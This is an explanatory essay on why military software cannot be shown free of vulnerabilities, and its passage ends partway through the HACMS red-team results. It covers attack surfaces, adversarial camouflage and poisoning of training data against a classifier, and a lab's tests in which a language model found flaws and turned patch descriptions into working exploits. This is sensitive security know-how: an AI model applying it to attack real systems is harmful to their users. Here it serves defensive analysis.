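# Why military software cannot be made completely secure, and what unexplained machine learning adds

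## What counts as a cyber vulnerability in a military system, and what does machine learning add?

Cybersecurity means protecting computers and the information in them from attack. Many military computers are inside aircraft, missiles and ships, so an attack on their software can have physical effects. Computers carry out nearly all the functions of American weapon systems, from keeping a pilot's oxygen steady to intercepting incoming missiles, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Much of the equipment is old, and *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) describes defence leaders as still working to secure it.

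Two limits make it hard to show that a military system is secure. Ordinary software has more possible behaviours than anyone can check. Machine learning, which more and more military systems contain, adds components that get their behaviour from data, and their designers can only partly explain that behaviour. Most public evidence on these limits in military systems comes from the United States.

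### An example aircraft

To illustrate the terms, this section uses an invented example, a small uncrewed surveillance aircraft that patrols a stretch of road and reports the vehicles on it. A flight-control computer takes readings from motion sensors and a satellite-navigation receiver and moves the control surfaces many times a second. A separate mission computer stores the patrol route, runs the camera and passes each picture to an image classifier, a program that marks whatever it classifies as a vehicle. A radio link carries commands from a ground station to the aircraft and sends pictures and markings back. A data cable connects the two computers so that the mission computer can send the next waypoint to the flight-control computer. The aircraft carries no weapon, but commanders act on its reports.

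### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw or property of a system that an adversary can use to make it do something its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method for using a vulnerability, such as a particular radio message, file or sequence of steps. A vulnerability can exist in a system for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

Official definitions of a vulnerability differ in scope. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists well over a dozen. Some cover only mistakes in software. One, from the 2022 glossary for US national security systems, covers a "known weakness", which, read literally, excludes flaws nobody has found yet. Another from the same glossary covers any characteristic of design, location or operation that leaves a system open to disruption or exploitation.

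Whether a classifier's errors count as a vulnerability depends on the definition. Suppose the aircraft's classifier misses trucks under a certain pattern of netting. No programmer made a mistake, and the program runs exactly as written, so under the narrow definitions nothing is wrong with the software. Under the broad ones, the aircraft has a vulnerability as soon as an opponent can get the netting. The broad definitions are more useful because the opponent gains the same advantage whether or not a programmer made a mistake. They also mean that an ordinary error can become a vulnerability. For example, poor performance in fog is a reliability problem until an opponent starts moving trucks on foggy mornings to avoid detection.

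### Where data enters the aircraft

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put data or commands into it. NIST's definition in *attack surface* also includes the points where an attacker can take data out. Engineers usually sort the harm from an attack into losses of confidentiality (the wrong people read the data), integrity (the wrong people change it) and availability (the data or the service is missing when someone needs it).

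The radio receiver is the obvious entry point for an attacker. Its software has to unpack a message before it can check whether the message is genuine, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can try to exploit a flaw in the unpacking code. Jamming alone cuts the operators' link. An attacker can issue commands with a stolen key, or without one if the designers left out the check on the sender. If the downlink is unencrypted, people on the ground can use the pictures to learn what the operators are looking at.

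An aircraft's navigation receiver picks up faint signals from satellites. A stronger false signal can shift the aircraft's computed position, and a working flight-control computer will then steer the aircraft to the wrong place. GAO warned that an attack on outside positioning or command systems can compromise a weapon's mission even when the attacker never touches the weapon.

Before each flight, a technician loads the route and maps onto the aircraft from a laptop or memory stick. GAO also noted that attackers can use USB devices and discs to reach even "air-gapped" systems, which have no direct internet connection. Malicious code that arrives this way bypasses the radio's defences and may stay on the aircraft from one flight to the next.

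An attacker who takes over a workstation in the ground station may not need a flaw in the aircraft, because the ground station encrypts the false commands correctly and sends them from the right transmitter.

The camera is easier to overlook as an input. Anybody on the road can change the light that reaches it with paint, netting or a decoy. An opponent can use this to cause a false report, in which the classifier misses a truck or marks a plywood shape as one.

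Some data enters the system long before take-off. Weapon systems often rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities. Someone who tampers with the example pictures used to train the classifier can also influence what it marks.

Attackers combine such openings. They tend to take the easiest way in and then widen their access. On the aircraft, an attacker who takes over the mission computer through a flaw in its picture-handling software can also control where the aircraft flies, if the flight-control computer accepts any waypoint that comes down the shared cable. Researchers showed the same pattern in a Jeep Cherokee in 2015, a case that GAO recounted. They entered remotely through an internet-connected component, crossed to the car's internal data network, and from there could shut off the engine and control the brakes.

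### Specification, verification, validation and assurance

None of this counts as misbehaviour unless somebody has first decided what the aircraft should do. A specification states, in prose or mathematics, what a system must and must not do. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was right for the intended use. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) summarises verification as confirming that engineers built the system correctly, and validation as confirming that they built the right system.

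A system can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the aircraft's specification requires it to carry out any correctly formatted command within half a second. If the contractor builds exactly that, the aircraft passes verification, but it will carry out commands from anyone with a transmitter, because the specification doesn't require them to come from the ground station. NIST lists a missing requirement as an example of a weakness, alongside coding errors and outdated encryption. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that requirements written in everyday language are often imprecise, so software can meet them and still not perform as its buyers expected.

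Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. NIST's *System Assurance* defines it more strictly to include confidence that the system is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. Nobody can fully meet that standard if, as GAO stated, "no system can be completely secure". The NIST engineering guide offers a more workable standard, under which security is adequate when it reaches a minimum tolerable level and any further improvement would do disproportionate damage to other goals, such as performance.

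Engineers justify their confidence in a system with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. For the aircraft, one claim might be that only the ground station can command it. The evidence could include a review of the code that checks who sent each command, the results of attempts to break in by radio, and records of who handled the encryption keys. The argument would also assume that nobody has taken over the ground station, which an opponent could try to do.

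### Who builds, tests and approves

In the United States, a contractor designs and builds a system like this one. A programme office, the government team that runs the purchase, plans and carries out its cybersecurity measures. Military test organisations assess the result, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent office in the Pentagon, oversees their tests. An authorising official then approves the system for operation if they judge its cyber risk acceptable, but no one in this process certifies that the risk is gone.

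Parts of that division of work have changed since GAO described it in 2018. In September 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework. It criticised the old framework for static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The new process has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and relies on automated monitoring to keep a system's authorisation continuously up to date.

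Independent testing has shrunk over the same period. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E's authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which drew on a later GAO audit. Staffing had risen to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. The auditors identified a risk that flawed systems would reach troops but did not confirm a case.

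### How training produces a classifier

All of these people can ask to see the code. That request makes sense for most of the aircraft's software. For example, a programmer may have written that the aircraft must turn for home when battery voltage falls below 21 volts, and a reviewer can find that line and dispute the number. But nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for identifying trucks from the pixels of a photograph, in every light and from every angle, so the contractor trains a neural network to do it.

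A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A picture goes in as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies its incoming values by parameters, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function, for example one that turns negative results into zero. It then passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a score between 0 and 1, and the mission computer marks a vehicle when the score passes a threshold, say 0.8. If $x$ stands for the picture and $\theta$ for all the parameters, the score is $f_\theta(x)$.

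Training sets the parameters. The contractor collects pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and people give each one a label $y_i$, 1 for a vehicle and 0 for none. The parameters start at random values, so the early scores are worthless. A loss function measures how bad they are:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The training program works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

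$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, each usually based on a small batch of pictures, the scores fit the labels well. The contractor tests the network on pictures kept out of training, freezes the parameters and loads them onto the mission computer. In flight, the aircraft only runs the calculation.

No line of code in this process specifies what a vehicle looks like. The program that runs the network is short and readable, and with different parameters it could sort cats from dogs. The National Academies explained that a human auditor cannot judge whether a model is safe or reliable by looking at its code, because the model's behaviour depends on parameters, which can number in the billions and get their values from training.

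The labelled pictures also largely take the place of a specification. If the people who labelled them disagreed about burnt-out trucks, or never saw one covered in snow, the gap may not appear in any document a reviewer could read.

### Two different limits

Being able to read ordinary code makes it much easier to check. For example, a reviewer who sees that a line of code treats every battery reading below 21 volts alike can let one test stand for thousands of cases. But a routine that takes just two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Real programs also have memory, timing and many interacting parts, so a reviewer may understand each line and still be unable to check everything the lines can do together.

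Anyone with access to the classifier can likewise run it on as many pictures as they like and record the answers. But they cannot read a rule in the parameters that would tell them how it will treat the next picture, though researchers have methods that recover parts of an explanation. Testing one picture also doesn't reliably show how the classifier will treat similar ones. The National Academies noted that a small change in a network's input can have a large effect on its output, and an adversary can craft changes too slight for a person to notice. The classifier, like ordinary code, has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and it lacks the readable rules that make this problem partly manageable in ordinary code.

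Kroll, Michael and Thaw (2021) argue in *Enhancing Cybersecurity via Artificial Intelligence* that testers can still assess whether a learned component is fit for a specified task. They argue that a trained model still maps inputs to outputs by a fixed rule, even if the rule is implicit and hard to state, and that its builders still work from requirements. They concede that the testing techniques are less developed than those for ordinary software, which are themselves hard to apply well. They also warn that automated systems can fail outside the context they were designed for. For example, a program that identifies dog breeds will probably do badly on cats.

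Their argument holds best for narrow claims. With enough representative pictures, testers can check whether the aircraft's classifier finds nine out of ten trucks on dry roads in daylight. But a good average over test pictures does little to show that no opponent can hide a truck from the classifier, because that claim covers every scene an opponent could arrange.

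## Why can nobody show that a large program has no vulnerabilities?

Ordinary software raises the same difficulty as the hidden truck. A claim that a program has no vulnerabilities covers every message anyone could send it, every behaviour that could help an adversary and every machine that runs it. A single vulnerability refutes the claim, but a search that finds none does not prove it. There are four obstacles to a proof: a theorem about what programs can decide, the number of possible inputs, requirements nobody has thought of, and differences between the program as engineers analyse it and the machine that runs it. The theorem is the best known but matters least in practice.

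### Rice's theorem

No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it could ever transmit the surveillance aircraft's encryption key. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

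The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program $P$ eventually stops when it runs on an input $x$. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and input. Suppose an algorithm $H$ could. Then a programmer could write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. If $H$ outputs yes, $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs no, $D$ stops. When $D$ runs on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when $H$ outputs that it doesn't, so $H$ is wrong about $D$.

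A perfect checker for leaked keys would solve the halting problem. To find out whether $P$ stops on $x$, write a new program $Q$ that runs $P$ on $x$ inside a simulator that blocks all transmissions, and then transmits the key. $Q$ reaches its last step only if $P$ stops:

$$Q \text{ transmits the key} \iff P \text{ stops on } x$$

The checker's answer about $Q$ would therefore show whether $P$ stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. With small adjustments, the same construction works for any other non-trivial behaviour.

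This rules out a single method that decides every program. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program never transmits the key, which may be easy if the program has no access to the key. A checker can also answer "don't know", or make mistakes in a known direction. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, describes how practical tools do this. Some consider more behaviours than the program has and report flaws that don't exist, while others consider fewer and miss real flaws. A developer can also overlook a real flaw among hundreds of false alarms. Böhme notes that researchers cannot yet measure how much assurance is lost through such shortcuts.

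The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. The aircraft's computers have a fixed amount, so in principle a checker could follow a program through every state until it stopped or repeated a state. But a computer with one megabyte of memory has $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, which is far too many to check. For any particular military system, then, the number of states is a much more serious obstacle than the theorem.

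### Too many inputs to test

Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take one fast computer about 585 years. A million such computers would finish in about five hours, so a tester with enough money might manage it. With a third 32-bit number, the same million computers would need about 2.5 million years. A 1,000-byte radio message has $2^{8000}$ possible values.

Testers therefore run a sample, and statistics can tell them something useful about the rest. Let $p$ be the probability that a message from normal use makes the program fail. If the trials are independent, the chance that $n$ of them in a row all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

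$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 messages of the kind they tested.

The rule gives no protection against somebody who picks the message. To see why, write $D(x)$ for the probability that normal use produces input $x$, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the program fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity that the testers bounded is

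$$p=\sum_x D(x)\,F(x)$$

An attacker chooses which inputs to send instead of drawing them from $D$. Suppose the aircraft's command routine mishandles exactly one 64-bit value. A billion random tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of hitting it, and the testers' bound of three failures per billion messages will be true for random messages. But an attacker who finds the value by reading the code can make the program fail every time by sending it.

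Security testers try to improve on plain sampling with fuzzing. They feed a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watch for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build further variations on it. Fuzzing finds many flaws but can still miss some. Böhme gives the example of Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions. It had been fuzzed for years before someone found a one-line division by zero by carefully reading the code.

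A large program has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testing alone cannot show that it has no vulnerabilities. Size is less of an obstacle to reasoning about the code, because an argument about a line of code can cover all its inputs at once, and a mathematical proof can extend this to a whole program.

### Requirements nobody has thought of

*How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025) gives two reasons why no one can guarantee that a system is free of security flaws. One is that even someone who could check every input would need to know what to check for.

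One of his cases is speculative execution. A processor often reaches a fork in a program before it has the data that decide which path to take. To save time, it predicts the path, continues along it, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The program's answers are the same either way, so the technique seemed only to increase speed. But the discarded work changes which data are in the processor's cache, a memory that is faster to read than main memory. By timing reads, an attacker can work out secret values, including encryption keys. Researchers disclosed this attack, known as Spectre, in January 2018.

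Cryptographers had worried about timing leaks since the 1990s, but hardly anyone had required that a processor's discarded work leave no measurable trace. Spectre even affected seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers had proved mathematically that it kept data confidential. Their definition of confidentiality did not cover this kind of timing leak.

Engineers who know about a requirement still have to turn it into a rule that a tool can enforce. Here, they want a program to take the same time whatever secret it handles. They can forbid speculation at forks that depend on a secret, which deals with Spectre. They would need another rule, about the cache, to deal with a related attack, Meltdown, and more rules for whatever optimisations chip designers add later. Each rule covers only part of what engineers want, so attackers can exploit timing differences that none of the rules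 prevent.

The missing requirement can also be very simple. In 2018 Google gave Android phones a tool for cropping pictures. Five years later, researchers found that it left the cropped-out data in the file, so people who thought they had cut out a credit card number may have sent it anyway.

Something similar could happen on the surveillance aircraft. Suppose its software compresses each picture and then encrypts it. Busy scenes compress less well, so the amount of data sent over the radio link depends on what the camera is filming. Someone on the road could wave a large sheet and check whether the amount of data changes. This could tell them whether the camera is pointed at them, without their having to break the encryption. A specification that only required encryption would not rule out this leak.

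Böhme's argument is an induction from past surprises, not a theorem, but it is hard to rebut. Nobody can certify that a list of security requirements is complete, and neither faster computers nor better proofs would change that. The argument does not apply to narrow claims, such as the claim that a routine never writes outside its own memory, because everyone already knows what to check.

### The gap between the model and the machine

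Böhme's other reason is that engineers reason about a model of a system and then make claims about the real one. Even source code is a model. A compiler translates it into machine instructions and a processor carries them out, and either step can introduce behaviour that isn't visible in the source.

Zenbleed, a flaw made public in 2023, was in AMD's Zen 2 processors. Under rare timing conditions, they recovered incorrectly from a wrong prediction and exposed data from other programs, including those in separate virtual machines. The data came from operations as basic as copying memory or comparing text. Even a correct program, compiled correctly, could leak secrets to an attacker running code on the same processor. On the aircraft, Zenbleed would matter if the contractor ran several programs on one such chip and relied on the chip to keep an attacker who had taken over one program from reading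 the others' data.

The compiler can also remove safety checks that a programmer wrote. The standards for C and C++, the languages of much operating-system and embedded software, leave some operations undefined, such as writing past the end of a list or letting certain sums grow too large for their storage. A compiler may assume that these never happen. Böhme's 2024 paper describes a case in which a programmer adds a check for a sum that has grown too large, but the check itself relies on the undefined operation. The compiler may then remove the check and leave the original problem in place, while a reviewer would still see the check in the source code.

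Every analysis uses a model, so the gap between the model and the real system never closes completely. Engineers can narrow it, for instance by examining the compiled program as well as the source or by choosing simpler processors. The size of the remaining gap depends on the hardware and on what an attacker can reach.

### Memory-safe languages and their limits

Undefined behaviour, which includes memory errors, accounts for a large share of serious flaws. According to Böhme's 2025 article, it accounts for 72% of the exploits that defenders have caught in real attacks, 86% of critical vulnerabilities in Android and 70% of those in the Chrome browser. These figures come from consumer software and may differ for weapon systems.

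Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors. The compiler rejects code that could access memory wrongly, or the running program stops before the access happens. These checks rule out a whole class of flaws in advance, which testing cannot do.

But the protection is incomplete. Code that controls hardware has to handle raw memory addresses, so Rust lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. Programs in safe languages also often call older C libraries. Böhme cites an attack by Mergendahl and colleagues on programs that mixed C and Rust, each with its own defence. The attack corrupted memory in the C part, where nothing prevented it, and used that corruption to take control in the Rust part.

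A memory-safe language also doesn't supply missing requirements. If the requirements don't include checking who sent a command, an aircraft may accept commands from anyone, even if its software is written in Rust. Stopping a program at a bad memory access can also be a failure, because a flight-control program that halts no longer controls the aircraft.

Someone would also have to rewrite the old code, and its developers may not want to. Daniel Stenberg, the main developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has said he doesn't believe in rewrites and prefers to replace components gradually. He thinks curl might be mostly in Rust in 10 years, in 20, or never.

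### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Tests from April 2026 show how long flaws can survive in code that many experts have examined. The AI company Anthropic ran them with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it had decided not to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the procedure. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and told the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported a vulnerability with a demonstration or stated that it had found nothing. The team also had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and gave each copy of the model a different file to start from.

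Most of the published findings are memory errors. The team chose them partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically, so a false report is easy to catch. The results are therefore better evidence about memory errors than about missing requirements, for which no such tool exists.

The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls and routers. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and it had been there for 27 years. It combined two mistakes. The code checked the end of a range of numbers but not the start, which was normally harmless. Elsewhere, the code would fail if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one. This could happen because computers store such numbers in a fixed number of bits, so very distant values wrap around and both comparisons could come out true. A reviewer could reasonably have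 dismissed that case as impossible.

Finding it took about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The FFmpeg flaw better illustrates the limits of testing. Many services and products use the FFmpeg library to decode video, and researchers have fuzzed it so heavily that they have written papers on how to do it. Its decoder for the common H.264 format divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table reserves one value to mean "no slice yet". The slice count had no upper limit, so in a frame with tens of thousands of slices, a real slice could receive the reserved number. The decoder would then treat a non-existent part of the picture as real and write outside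 its memory.

Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, so ordinary use never came close to triggering the fault. Random changes to a video file are also very unlikely to produce a frame with that many valid slices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme to use the model for defence, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. None of those runs used the value that triggers the fault. If they had been independent samples of normal video, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about one in 1.7 million, and that estimate could have been correct for normal video.

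Human reviewers missed the flaw for a different reason. The reserved value is a common programming idiom, and each piece of code looks sensible alone. The mistake is in how a large counter relates to a table with smaller entries. It dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody restructured the code. To catch it then, a reviewer would have had to question a seven-year-old assumption. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

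The model also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets several customers share one physical computer while keeping them apart. The developers had written the monitor in a memory-safe language, but such software needs some unsafe sections, and the flaw was in one of them. It let a program inside a virtual machine write to the host's memory. The model could not build a working exploit from the flaw, and the team withheld the product's name because the flaw was still unpatched.

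### Independent evidence and later results

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic reported that the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had patched their flaws, which is evidence that those two were real. Its wider claim that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities is harder to check.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, gave the first substantial numbers. The model had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two measures differ slightly, but the larger sample suggests that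 the model often overrates its findings.

The update also cited results from other organisations. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. These organisations have no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, though we can't tell from Mozilla's number how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

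Sceptics have focused on how few flaws anyone has fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records as of 2 November, of which the company had published 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had come since September, while duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, could credit Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found evidence that attackers had used two of those flaws.

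Some of these comparisons understate the model's performance. Anthropic (2026) defines the larger total as every crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, so 217 fixes out of 37,966 is not a success rate. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since VulnCheck's own list is twice as long. The low number of real attacks is also consistent with defenders having found the flaws first. But Anthropic's accuracy figure overstates the model's performance, because it counts duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix as correct. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that the company withheld the details outsiders would need to judge its claims, and disputed that the model was better than its rivals at finding vulnerabilities.

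The most useful outside evidence comes from curl. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that years of worthless AI-generated reports gave way to many good ones around March 2026, before Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Mythos found a single vulnerability in curl in early May. This did not mean that little was left to find, because a community effort later found 18 more, one of them 25 years old (SecurityWeek, *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*). In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced another 22 for the October release, including one "rather significant flaw".

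So one of the strongest available tools found one flaw in a program that had at least 40 others. Most of the others were minor, which is to curl's credit. But a nearly clean result from such a tool is weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

Later reports on curl show why counts vary so much. Anthropic sent the project 45 findings from a new scanning service. VulnCheck noted that, of the 34 published, curl's developers had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg wrote that 41 of the 45 had identified some problem. Both accounts can be true because a real bug may be useless to an attacker. He called the findings fairly trivial and was considering whether to stop taking part.

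### Will these tools favour defenders?

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition in which attackers may have the advantage. They compare the models to fuzzers, which people feared would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but fuzzing also became a routine way to find flaws before attackers could.

A good argument for this is that developers can search their code before they release it, when attackers don't yet have it, and one repair protects every user. Mozilla's results are consistent with that argument. Anthropic also reported that customers of a related product fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

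After a flaw is found, people still have to check it and fix it. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. There were still too few people in the autumn. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them.

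A published fix also helps attackers find the flaw it removes, and anyone who has not installed it is still exposed. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn public descriptions of fixed flaws into working exploits without human help. One Linux exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the real browser would have been harder to attack.

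The comparison with fuzzers therefore applies best to software whose owners can repair it quickly and update every copy. Much military equipment goes months or years without an update, so easier exploit development could outweigh the benefit there for a long time. Nobody yet has evidence that repairs are catching up overall.

### Security as the attacker's cost

If nobody can show that a program is free of vulnerabilities, engineers need another way to compare the security of programs. Böhme proposes the cost of a successful attack. His example is phone "jailbreaking", which means removing the restrictions set by the phone's maker. New jailbreaks kept appearing, so the makers' defences failed by an all-or-nothing standard, but each defence made the next attack harder. Being able to read and write the memory of the operating system's core was once enough for a jailbreak. A few years later,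 researchers who could do this needed another eight months to complete one.

The price of an exploit is a rough measure of how hard a system is to attack. Böhme reports that two brokers offered $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete set of exploits that would take lasting control of a phone, and that a third later offered $20 million. If a company publicly offers a reward for reporting a flaw and nobody claims it, the company has some evidence that an attack costs more than the reward.

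He adds that developers should treat each successful attack as a counterexample to their methods as well as to their program. After the FFmpeg discovery, for example, they could fix that line and build a check for other counters that can outgrow their tables. Developers can improve security step by step this way without claiming that the work is finished.

Attacker cost is a more realistic standard than perfection, but it is hard to apply to weapons. Exploit prices reflect demand as well as difficulty, and a government at war may pay far more than any broker. The cost can also fall suddenly when a new tool appears, so an estimate from before April 2026 may be too high. Böhme also points out that a system can appear secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. An enemy may save its best exploits for a war, so years of peace without a known attack are weak evidence that an attack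 would be expensive.

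## What does a mathematical proof of software guarantee?

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A proof can cover every input, and Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof for a particular program. The proof guarantees only what the specification states, and the guarantee depends on hardware and tools that the proof assumes to be correct.

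### Proving a small program

Suppose the surveillance aircraft's battery has $n$ temperature sensors, with readings $a_0$ to $a_{n-1}$, and a short routine has to find the highest reading. It goes through the list in order and keeps the highest value so far in $m$:

```
m = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m = a[i]
    i = i + 1
return m
```

The proof starts from a specification. This one assumes that the list contains at least one reading, and it sets two conditions on the result:

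$$a_k \le m \ \text{ for every } k<n, \qquad m = a_k \ \text{ for some } k<n$$

So $m$ must be at least as high as every reading, and it must be one of the readings. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it, a routine that always returned the largest number the computer can store would count as correct.

The next step is to find an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here, the invariant is that $m$ is the highest of the first $i$ readings:

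$$1 \le i \le n, \qquad a_k \le m \ \text{ for every } k<i, \qquad m = a_k \ \text{ for some } k<i$$

The invariant is true at the start, when $i$ is 1 and $m$ is the first reading. Each pass through the loop keeps it true. If $a_i$ is higher than $m$, the routine replaces $m$ with $a_i$; otherwise $m$ was already at least as high. So $m$ is now the highest of the first $i+1$ readings, and $i$ goes up by one. The loop stops when $i$ reaches $n$, and the invariant is then the same statement as the specification. The loop must stop because $n-i$ falls by one on every pass.

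The invariant also rules out a memory error. Inside the loop, $i$ is always between 1 and $n-1$, so the routine never reads outside the list. A hundred 32-bit readings can form $2^{3200}$ different lists, and this short argument covers all of them.

People make mistakes in such arguments, so a program checks them. In SPARK, a version of the Ada language for critical software, programmers write the specification and invariants next to the code. A tool breaks the argument into small logical statements called proof obligations and passes them to a solver, which searches for counterexamples. One obligation here is that any pass through the loop that starts with the invariant true also ends with it true. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, someone writes out the proof and a small core program checks every step.

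### The seL4 microkernel

The best-known proof of this kind for an operating system is about seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A microkernel does little else, and drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the developers of the seL4 kernel proved in Isabelle that its compiled code behaves as its specification requires, and that this behaviour protects confidentiality and integrity between programs.

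The kernel isolates programs with capabilities, which are tokens that let a program use a particular piece of memory or channel. A program without the right token can't get access, even if an attacker controls it completely. But the system's designers decide which programs get which tokens. If they give a camera program a token for writing to the flight controls, a correct kernel will allow those writes.

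The proofs also assume that the processor works as its mathematical model describes and that some start-up code and hand-written machine instructions are correct. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, which is why Spectre could affect seL4. Researchers had already been studying timing channels on seL4 for years, and *Formally verified software in the real world* cites a study from 2014. The proofs depend on the type of processor. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report of a project that used seL4 on two aircraft, includes separate verification work for ARM and 64-bit x86 chips.

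*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of code, and took 20 person-years. At that rate, a 100,000-line system would take about 230 person-years. Engineers therefore had good reason to prove a small kernel and use it to contain larger programs that would take too much work to prove.

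### The HACMS experiment

The main military trial of this approach was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Rockwell Collins led the aircraft project from August 2012 to April 2017. Its partners included Boeing, the software company Galois and the Australian group behind seL4. The team worked first on a hobby quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost ten metres long. Both aircraft had a flight-control computer and a separate mission computer for the radio and camera, much like the surveillance aircraft in the example.

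A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, first tested the unmodified aircraft. Cofer and colleagues report that the team easily compromised the quadcopter, for example by hijacking unencrypted communications. The team compromised the helicopter in less than an hour through configuration and memory problems in software from outside suppliers.

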